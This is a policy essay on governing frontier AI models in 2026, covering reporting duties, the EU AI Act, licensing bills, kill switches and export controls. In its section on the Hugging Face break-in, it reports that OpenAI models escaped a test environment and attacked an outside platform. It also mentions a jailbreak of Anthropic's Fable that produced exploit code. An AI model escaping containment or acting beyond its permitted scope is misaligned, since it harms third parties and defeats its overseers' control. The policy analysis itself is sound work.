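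McKernon and colleagues supported reporting but thought unconditional quarterly filings would put constant pressure on developers and reveal little about safety beyond what the twice-yearly updates they proposed would show. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*.

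President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The 10^26 threshold lasted a few months longer in the rule on exporting model weights, which measured models in the same way, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* points out. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reports that BIS's spring 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the reporting proposal at the "final rule stage". That entry may just be out of date, and a listing does not bring a rule into force.

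The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect these reports but left in place the Defense Production Act and an older order that delegates the Act's power to request information. A later administration could therefore try to revive the scheme without Congress, but its successor could end it just as quickly. Supporters who want a lasting duty have turned to statutes, including state laws and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act.

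### The European duty to notify

The European Union requires notification by law. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as presenting "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. Article 52 says the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of knowing that it will, so the notice can fall due before training ends. The provider may argue in the notice that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. If the provider does not send a notice, the Commission can still designate the model as presenting systemic risk once it learns of the model.

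The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Act did not allow the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Providers of models already on the European market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

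The EU thus requires notice earlier than McKernon and colleagues would, and at a tenth of the compute. It also publishes a list of these models, while protecting trade secrets. However, the duty applies only to companies that place models on the European market. A developer that uses a model only in its own American offices will generally have nothing to notify. Notification in the EU also comes with the Act's other duties, so the EU's experience will provide little evidence of how a registry would work on its own.

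### Whether voluntary disclosure is enough

Opponents of a new duty reply that the leading laboratories already disclose a good deal, and Kolt and colleagues agree. In 2024 they noted that the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 2 and Gemini were already reporting some of the information on their list, largely in the technical documents that accompany a release. Several companies had also promised the White House that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and some had promised the British government early access. The testing agreements with CAISI and the framework of August 2026 have since added to these arrangements. If fewer than twenty companies matter and most of them cooperate when officials ask, a compulsory register may look unnecessary.

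Supporters answer that voluntary disclosure fails when it is most needed. Kolt and colleagues note that reporting an accident can damage a developer's reputation and give plaintiffs evidence, while a competitor that reports nothing avoids both risks. The pressure to stay silent grows with the seriousness of the finding. A company will gladly publish tests that its model passes, but it has a strong reason to wait if it discovers something alarming just before a launch. Schuett and colleagues similarly assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

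The events of 2026 give this argument only partial support. Anthropic itself announced Mythos's skill at hacking, and a registry entry would not have settled how to respond. But the company took eighteen days to disclose publicly that the jailbroken Fable had written exploit code, though it may have needed the time to investigate. The White House heard about the jailbreak from Amazon, and a duty to report serious failures promptly would have given officials there a more dependable source.

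Most of what developers publish also concerns models they are about to sell, whereas Kolt and colleagues would require them to tell the government about future training runs, the data centres they will use and known weaknesses in the software they build with. No company would publish this information, and a promise to be open about finished products does not cover it. A confidential reporting duty would add most in these areas, even for laboratories with a good record. It would also allow penalties for false answers, which a voluntary scheme lacks.

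Kolt and colleagues, who support mandatory reporting, warn that some developers may decide not to test rigorously if they must hand over the results of their safety tests. The registry that McKernon and colleagues designed could have this effect, because it requires developers to report the results of any tests they have run but does not require them to run any. Kolt and colleagues suggest a "safe harbor", a rule that a company's own reports cannot increase its legal liability, together with penalties for misreporting and independent auditors to detect it. This rule would ease the fear of lawsuits, but it would not reassure a company that expects bad results to delay its product. The only way to learn about that company's model is to require the tests or to run them.

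## The case for mandatory testing and a power to block release

Under a registration or reporting rule, the developer decides what to do when a model tests badly. It can send officials an alarming report and release the model the next day. Supporters of pre-release approval think a government that learns a model is dangerous must be able to keep it off the market.

### The argument from other dangerous products

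In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argued that the United States should check the most powerful AI models before release, as it does cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Under his proposal, a developer could not release a model that failed.

His three precedents vary in strength. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it, and a nuclear reactor needs an operating licence. American carmakers certify their own new cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall if a car proves defective. Cars are therefore a precedent for binding standards and recalls, but they give little support to approval before sale.

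Sexton's stronger argument is that the government already stops releases. He says it stopped Fable 5 in June 2026 because another company reported a jailbreak, without first establishing that Fable was riskier than other models. He asks whether officials would have done the same to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similar in ability, or whether they were predisposed to punish Anthropic. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes the administration's steps since April as a de facto licensing regime. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, senior officials had considered FDA-style licensing. If the executive branch is going to block models anyway, Congress can at least settle who decides, what evidence they need and how long a block lasts.

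Under Sexton's proposal, testers would work both before and after a model's release, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be reversible where possible. The testers could be CAISI, with a much larger budget, or licensed private auditors. He concedes that a government tester could be slow, as the FDA can take years to act, and would give the White House an opening to interfere. He also concedes that private auditors might be lenient with the companies that pay them and would find it harder to obtain classified information.

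The memo says the government should not have "a standing veto" over models. But if a model that fails its review cannot go on sale, whoever runs the review has a veto, and Sexton's conditions only limit how they can use it.

### Amodei's four risks

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a more limited proposal in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalled that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results. He concluded from Mythos Preview that disclosure was no longer enough, because the hacking risk had arrived. He believes that biological risks may soon follow, and that models acting outside human control may come not long after.

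Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs. Developers would have to submit models above a compute threshold to a qualified outside tester, either a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tester would look at four risks:

- hacking
- biological weapons
- loss of control over the AI system
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

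The government could then block or reverse a release, but only if it judged the risk unacceptable. The law would have to protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Amodei thinks tougher rules may become necessary if AI systems come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he would not write them yet.

Amodei is asking for a rule that would bind his own company, which gives the proposal some credibility. But Anthropic can afford the tests more easily than a small competitor could, and because it is in a public feud with the administration, it would benefit greatly from protection against political favouritism.

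Some campaigners want the government to do more. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to Senate leaders with a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. They asked for compulsory safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to add stricter rules. The advocacy group has also proposed making federal contracts depend on passing a review. This would be milder, because a company willing to lose the government's business could still release its model. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable even though Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models.

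### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills internally when the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the attacker was a combination of OpenAI's GPT and a model the company had not yet released. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack.

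OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on July 21. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" in the most powerful models. The break-in drew attention to the bill, but work on it had begun before OpenAI's disclosure. The draft that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu published as the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is time-stamped July 13.

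Older proposals also drew renewed interest. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a testing bill in September 2025. A year later they sent a letter asking for a vote on it, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the damage such systems could do, and that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender also attributes the renewed interest to public warnings that month from several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, who said their own products might threaten humanity's existence.

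The incident happened before release, so a law that applied only when a model went on sale would not have prevented it. This makes it an awkward argument for requiring approval before release. In its letter, the coalition addresses this by asking for more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally.

### Four measures in Congress

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill counts anyone who takes steps to start training a qualifying system as a developer, so the duty could begin long before a launch. No one could give outsiders access to such a system, or publish its weights, without complying.

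Hawley and Blumenthal's bill penalises a developer for staying out of the programme but sets no standard that a model must meet, so it stops short of licensing. A developer whose model performed terribly in testing would receive a formal report on the model's risks and could still release it. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended standards and licensing requirements. The programme would also draw up options, which could include nationalisation, for use if AI far beyond human ability seemed likely to arise. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

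The American AI Security Act is a House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that it would give the NSA full access to powerful models before release to check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill would make the voluntary access in Executive Order 14409 mandatory and extend it beyond hacking. On the day Trump signed the order, Gottheimer complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). Mills does not say what the NSA could do about a model it found dangerous.

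The Kill Switch Act is mainly an emergency measure that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model that threatened catastrophic harm. The company would have to warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied, and officials would check by audit or inspection. Lieu argues that the government had nothing "between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world", so his bill would have officials restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. As introduced, the bill excludes open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the orders as applying to deployed models, so it is doubtful that they would have covered the agents in OpenAI's internal test.

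Only the Senate negotiations clearly include the power that Sexton and Amodei want. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar are discussing a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters). Developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. These details come from aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

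| Measure | Trigger | Testing body | Penalty | Appeal | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compute threshold | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | No clause in the bill | Sponsors pressing for a Senate vote |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $500 million in yearly revenue from a model whose training compute cost over $100 million | None before release | Up to $2 million a day for lacking a switch, $20 million a day for defying an order | None in Roll Call's account | Introduced July 23 |
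| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Blocked release | Federal court | Stalled, with no bill introduced |
| American AI Security Act | "Most powerful" models | NSA | None in Mills's account | None in Mills's account | Introduced September 18 |

A company could probably challenge an order in court even under a bill with no appeal clause, because American administrative law generally allows such suits. The bigger problem is delay, since a frontier model can fall behind its rivals within months and a developer that won its case after a year would be left with an outdated product. None of the available accounts of the Senate talks mentions a deadline for the courts.

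None of the four was close to becoming law. Solender reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted past the November election, and that he said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Senators Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said the committee could take up a bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

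### Whether a model can be tested like a medicine

A company that wants to sell a drug tells the FDA which disease the drug is meant to treat, at what dose and in which patients. It then runs trials that compare patients taking the drug with patients taking a placebo or an existing treatment, and the FDA weighs the benefits against the risks for that use. A general-purpose model has no such defined use. The same model may help a pupil with algebra, repair a bank's software or look for ways to hack the bank, so nobody can weigh the benefits against the risks for everything people might ask it to do.

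There is also no accepted method for testing AI models, which is why McKernon and colleagues prescribed no tests for their registry. Drug trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug as directed, but AI testers must also anticipate users who try to make the model do harm. According to Anthropic, government testers were among those who had tried to break Fable's safeguards before Amazon's researchers got past them, so a mandatory test by the same government testers would probably have cleared the model.

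Drug approval is also slow. Amodei says a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants the FDA to move faster on medicines that AI helps to discover. Sexton gives the example of a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, after years of use in Europe and Asia.

Supporters can answer that regulators need not ask so broad a question. Much of the work of approving a drug goes into proving that it is effective, and nobody proposes that for AI models. Under Amodei's plan, testers would examine only the four risks. They might test whether a model gives someone without training serious help in making a biological weapon, which specialists can investigate without knowing everything else the model is good for. Sexton accepts that clearing a model is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", which is why he wants testing to continue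 after release. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would deal with the lack of good tests differently, by collecting several years of results before Congress had to choose a pass mark.

That makes the comparison with medicines less damaging, though a regulator would still have to decide how much dangerous help is too much. For hacking, that depends on who is using the model. A complete block on Mythos Preview would have kept it from people repairing software as well as from attackers. Giving trusted defenders early access, as Anthropic did though no law required it, reduces this harm. The case for a power to block is stronger for biological weapons, because far fewer people have a legitimate need for the dangerous help and a software update cannot repair the damage.

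## The case for export controls on the models themselves

A block on release keeps a dangerous model from everyone, including people who would use it to repair software. Export controls are meant to keep it from foreign rivals while letting Americans use it. Two administrations have tried to apply them to AI models. President Biden's officials published a rule restricting model weights in January 2025, and President Trump's Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting access in June 2026. Both administrations wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign adversaries, but the letter has a weaker legal basis than the rule.

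### Chips and the models they train

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and BIS defends the restrictions by pointing to what the chips can produce. BIS justifies *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, on the grounds that large amounts of computing power can train and run models useful for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. If the model is the danger, a rival who obtains the finished weights has skipped the costly training that the chip controls are meant to obstruct. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original.

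Biden's officials applied this reasoning to model weights. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) warned that wider access to capable models would help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons, mount powerful cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance. Matthew Borman, a senior Commerce official, spoke of "the quintessential dual-use nature of artificial intelligence". Dual-use law exists for goods with legitimate civilian uses, so the fact that a model has such uses does not rebut Borman's point.

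Trump's officials compared the model more directly to a weapon. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the jailbreak of Fable 5 enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Export rules already cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If an American firm needs a licence to sell a foreign customer a tool for breaking into computers, supporters of controls can fairly ask why it should need none to rent that customer a model that finds an unknown flaw and writes the tool on request.

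The comparison with missiles fits model weights better than remote access. A developer that hands over weights loses control of them, as a missile exporter does on delivery. A company that sells remote access can refuse a request, keep a record of it and close the account. The case for restricting remote access therefore depends on how well those refusals work, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June.

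### The Diffusion Rule's control on weights

BIS announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. Much of it concerned chips, but it also added model weights to the control list under a new entry, 4E091. This entry imposed a worldwide licence requirement on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie, that was about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the control covered no existing model.

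The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than would be needed to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold for requiring a licence rose as open-weight models improved. For example, if matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would not need a licence. A Chinese developer could therefore narrow the American control by releasing a strong open-weight model.

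Some companies take an open model and train it further in private. They would need a licence for the result only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. For an open model trained with 10^26 operations, the percentage is the higher of the two. If x is the added training, and the total includes it, the control applies when

x > 0.25 × (10^26 + x), that is, when x > 3.3 × 10^25

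A company could thus add up to a third of the original training before it needed permission.

The rest depended on who would receive the weights. BIS sorted the world into three tiers:

- Tier 1 was the United States and eighteen partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan.
- Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
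- Tier 2 was everywhere else, from India and Israel to Poland and Switzerland.

A company headquartered in a Tier 1 country could receive weights without a licence and store them in a Tier 1 or Tier 2 country. Companies from the other two tiers faced a presumption of denial. An American developer could therefore run its model in a data centre in Warsaw but could not expect permission to give the weights to a Polish firm. The rules on chips were looser for Tier 2 countries, with BIS presuming approval until a country had received the equivalent of about 50,000 high-end chips.

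To qualify for the exemption, Tier 1 companies had to store the weights in a facility that met BIS's standards for data security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. These conditions may have been the most useful part of the control. A developer that keeps its weights secret has little desire to give them to a competitor, so a competitor is more likely to get them through theft, which a licence requirement does not prevent.

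The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls, so a laboratory in Abu Dhabi could have needed American permission to export its own model. It exempted permanent regular employees of Tier 1 companies from the deemed-export rule, so a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could have kept working with the weights.

### What is left of the rule

BIS withdrew its support in a press release on May 13, 2025, and told its staff not to enforce the rule. According to Jenner & Block, BIS called the framework "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) quotes BIS's complaint that the rule would have "saddled companies with burdensome new regulatory requirements". The risk-research firm Kharon also reported a diplomatic objection, that the tiers had downgraded dozens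 of countries "to second-tier status". These objections concern regulatory burden, complexity and foreign relations, not whether it would be dangerous for a rival to hold frontier weights.

The rule stayed formally in place for eighteen months. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the withdrawal in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

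The November 2026 chip rule made the repeal formal and deleted entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS kept two parts of the old framework, a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on chips made abroad with American technology. Neither concerns model weights, so the control list no longer has an entry written for them. Supplying weights to foreign military intelligence remains restricted, because that restriction applies to any item under BIS's jurisdiction.

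The November rule meanwhile tightened the controls on chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if they know that it will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Diffusion Rule's quotas equated 790 million of these units with about 50,000 high-end chips, which gives a rough idea of the limit:

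12,000,000 ÷ (790,000,000 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 760 chips

BIS restricts a Chinese company's use of about 760 chips in Malaysia because of the models the company might train on them, but in the same document it removed the only listing of finished models. These decisions are hard to reconcile, because BIS's reason for controlling the chips also supports some control on weights.

### The legal grounds of the June letter

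Entry 4E091 was still formally in force when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the entry as unavailable because BIS had rescinded the rule, but BIS had not yet formally done so. Still, using the entry would have required Commerce to enforce a rule that the administration had denounced, and the entry covered only model weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive.

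Lutnick cited two other provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is BIS's rule on foreign military intelligence, which lets BIS require a licence by letter.

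The objection to using the emerging-technology section is procedural. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the section requires before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging, and if not, what authority it had to skip that process. Jeffrey Kessler's defence in July, as S&P Global reported it, concerned only how BIS issues letters and did not explain how Commerce met the notice requirement for emerging technologies.

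The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. A release to a Canadian engineer in Seattle legally counts as an export to Canada, which is not one of those countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

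Commerce could reply that the danger was diversion, since an account in Toronto might be a front for the Chinese government and Anthropic had no reliable way to find out. This argument has some force for a product that anyone can sign up for, but an American citizen can also act as a front. The argument also does little to justify barring Anthropic's own foreign employees, whose names and employment histories the company knew.

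Relying on either provision also assumes that BIS can regulate models. The statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of another item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, well before anyone used the word for systems like these.

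### Whether remote access is an export

Even if a model is controlled technology, an export control applies only when someone exports it. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that a foreign customer's use of software on a remote server is not an export, as long as the customer receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have based their compliance on these opinions, and Mayer Brown found all three still on BIS's website when it wrote about the letter.

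BIS took a similar view of what counts as releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States. In a 2016 rule, it explained that "potential access" is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. On that reading, answering Fable's users did not release the model to them.

Critics also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a House bill. Rozenshtein thinks the House saw a need for the bill because export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign customers of American online software. Mayer Brown calls the bill a "legislative judgment" that BIS needs more authority to regulate remote access.

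The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions. Only one chamber has passed it, and legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have. BIS can also restrict some remote use without the bill. BIS (2026) presented the November chip rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing controls through overseas data centres, but the rule licenses the movement or changed use of physical chips. It would not have helped in June, when foreign customers were using models on Anthropic's own servers and no chip had to cross a border.

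### The government's best answer

Commerce might argue that remote access amounts to handing over the model, because users can distil it. The Harvard essay doubts that this argument would work. BIS's deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though engineers can reconstruct source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model is a poor reason to treat every conversation with it as a release.

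A better argument, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that a model's answer may be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for a cyberattack. If Fable gives a foreign user working exploit code, the user has received that information, so the argument doesn't require that the weights were transferred. The 2014 opinion leaves some room for this argument, because BIS warned in it that technology might pass to a customer even when software does not.

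This argument also explains why the jailbreak mattered legally. If Anthropic's classifiers blocked every controlled answer, foreigners could use the rest of the model without any export taking place. But if the classifiers were failing, Commerce could argue that it had to stop all foreign access until they worked, because nobody could tell in advance which conversation would produce controlled code.

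Lutnick, however, placed the licence requirement on the two models and named no class of answers. The Harvard essay adds that answers that do not yet exist are only potentially accessible, which recalls BIS's 2016 statement. The argument would also apply well beyond Anthropic, which says eight other models could write the exploit that Fable wrote. Either the developers of all these models were exporting controlled technology, or Commerce needed evidence that Fable could do something worse, and it has published none.

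### Why citizens lost the models too

Anthropic would have had to know every user's immigration status to separate those the letter barred from the citizens and permanent residents it did not. An internet address would not have helped much, because it shows only roughly where a computer is. The letter barred a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle but not a Canadian colleague with a green card at the next desk.

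Business customers were even harder to deal with. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many companies reach a model through their own software or through AI agents that send requests automatically. A single American account may include requests from foreign employees, contractors and affiliates unknown to Anthropic. Each customer would have had to identify who was behind its requests and reroute some of them. Anthropic had no time to arrange this, so it closed the models to everyone.

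A rule based on organisations would have avoided most of this. The Diffusion Rule was based on where a company had its headquarters, and it exempted regular staff of Tier 1 companies. Lutnick's June 26 letter, which Semafor quoted, similarly approved organisations along with their foreign staff. The worldwide shutdown therefore came from how Commerce drafted its first letter, and other export controls need not have the same effect.

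The first letter also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein observed that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The June 26 letter restored the foreign employees' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks but did not mention Fable, which they could not lawfully use until Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Rozenshtein argued that a standing rule of this kind would do more damage because American laboratories depend on foreign researchers and would struggle to recruit them. Supporters can answer that a foreign intelligence service might recruit someone inside a laboratory, but nationality is a poor guide to that risk. The letter excluded a British engineer on a work visa and allowed a Chinese engineer with permanent residence.

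### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, which has Canadian staff, filed its suit in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform". It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law that presidents use to impose sanctions.

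The sanctions law bars controls on "informational materials", and Legion argued that this protects Fable and its answers. That might be a good defence against a sanctions order, but Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act, and the Harvard essay notes that BIS's export rules contain no such limit. Legion's claim that Commerce exceeded its export powers is more promising, because Legion can cite BIS's own opinions about remote access.

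A week after Legion sued, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model or release it to foreigners in the United States, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). No ruling has been reported in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. The government can now argue that the case is moot because the order Legion asked the court to vacate no longer applies. Legion can reply that a defendant should not escape judgment by temporarily stopping the conduct it was sued over, and that Lutnick expressly kept the right to reimpose the controls.

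Legion might still lose if a court ruled on the legal question. Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautioned in June. It noted that legal commentators had expected the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation of Anthropic to fail in court, but it was still in force. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to HSF Kramer, although a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. Neither case decided whether remote access is an export, so the next developer to receive a letter like Anthropic's will have no court ruling on that point.

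## The case against compulsory registration and licensing

Before it restricted Fable in June 2026, the Trump administration had spent seventeen months promising to leave AI developers alone. Vice President Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents in this space" and paralyse a promising technology. Neil Chilson, a critic of AI licensing, quotes the speech with approval in Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. In the June 2 order published by the White House, President Trump credited America's lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

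Trump administration officials have wavered on requiring approval before release. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said they were studying a rule that models be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, then played this down. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) cites the exchange as an example of how quickly a technical decision becomes political once companies need permission.

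By the autumn the White House had returned to self-regulation. On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. That day Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill giving a new safety board access to models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz blocked it. He objected that it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority and wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching the biggest share offerings in history would really restrain themselves.

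### What the opponents would accept

Some opponents reject any new federal duty. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* argues that the main danger is government itself rather than private misconduct. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that harms such as cyber theft are already crimes, so enforcement agencies need resources, not new laws. Lyons (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, would rely on companies' reputations and on lawsuits after harm occurs. He notes that Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without any government order.

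Others object only to requirements that apply before release. Loesel (2026) supports voluntary testing by CAISI in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, a paper for the free-market James Madison Institute, and Castro wants Congress to give CAISI more money. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) suggested in *Kicking the Tires* that developers voluntarily give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release. They doubted that the president could compel this under the Defense Production Act, which does not clearly let officials demand a model.

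Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, went further after the June shutdown. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he called for a federal version of the state laws that make developers publish their safety plans, with private auditors to check compliance. He would consider making the auditors' certification compulsory. His opposition to licensing is therefore compatible with much of the case for mandatory reporting. Ball disclosed that he was going to work for OpenAI.

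### Delay

Chilson compares the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug takes to reach registration with the 10 to 15 months for which many AI models stay in use. The 30 days in Trump's order would take up 7 to 10 per cent of such a model's life, Warner's 45 days would take up 10 to 15 per cent, and the 90 days in the May draft would have taken up 20 to 30 per cent. The share of revenue at risk is larger because, as Ball points out, developers recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months on sale, before competitors catch up and margins fall.

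The harm from a delay depends on which developers are subject to it. If every American laboratory is delayed by the same 30 days, their relative positions stay the same, and the rival product that ends a model's profitable period also arrives 30 days late. But users get new models later, and the American lead over developers who face no review shrinks. Castro therefore stresses that foreign companies will keep releasing models, including open-weight ones. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* calls the race with China "a handy argument" that AI companies also use to seek bailouts and energy subsidies. The companies' interest in making this argument is a reason to check it, but does not show that it is wrong.

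Under the August framework, officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. That limits how much time they can save by testing a model while its developer finishes its own checks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a report that a company's employees would have limited access to the model during the review. If a laboratory uses each model to help build the next, the review would then delay research as well as sales.

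Chilson's most serious point is that officials have an incentive to delay approval. The public blames them when an approved drug harms people but seldom when people die waiting for one. The FDA approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Officials reviewing AI models would have the same incentive. Congress could counter it by allowing a developer to release its model unless officials object, with reasons, by a fixed date. Castro puts the Federal Aviation Administration's safety reviews of new aircraft at five to nine years, so Amodei's aviation model would need such a deadline.

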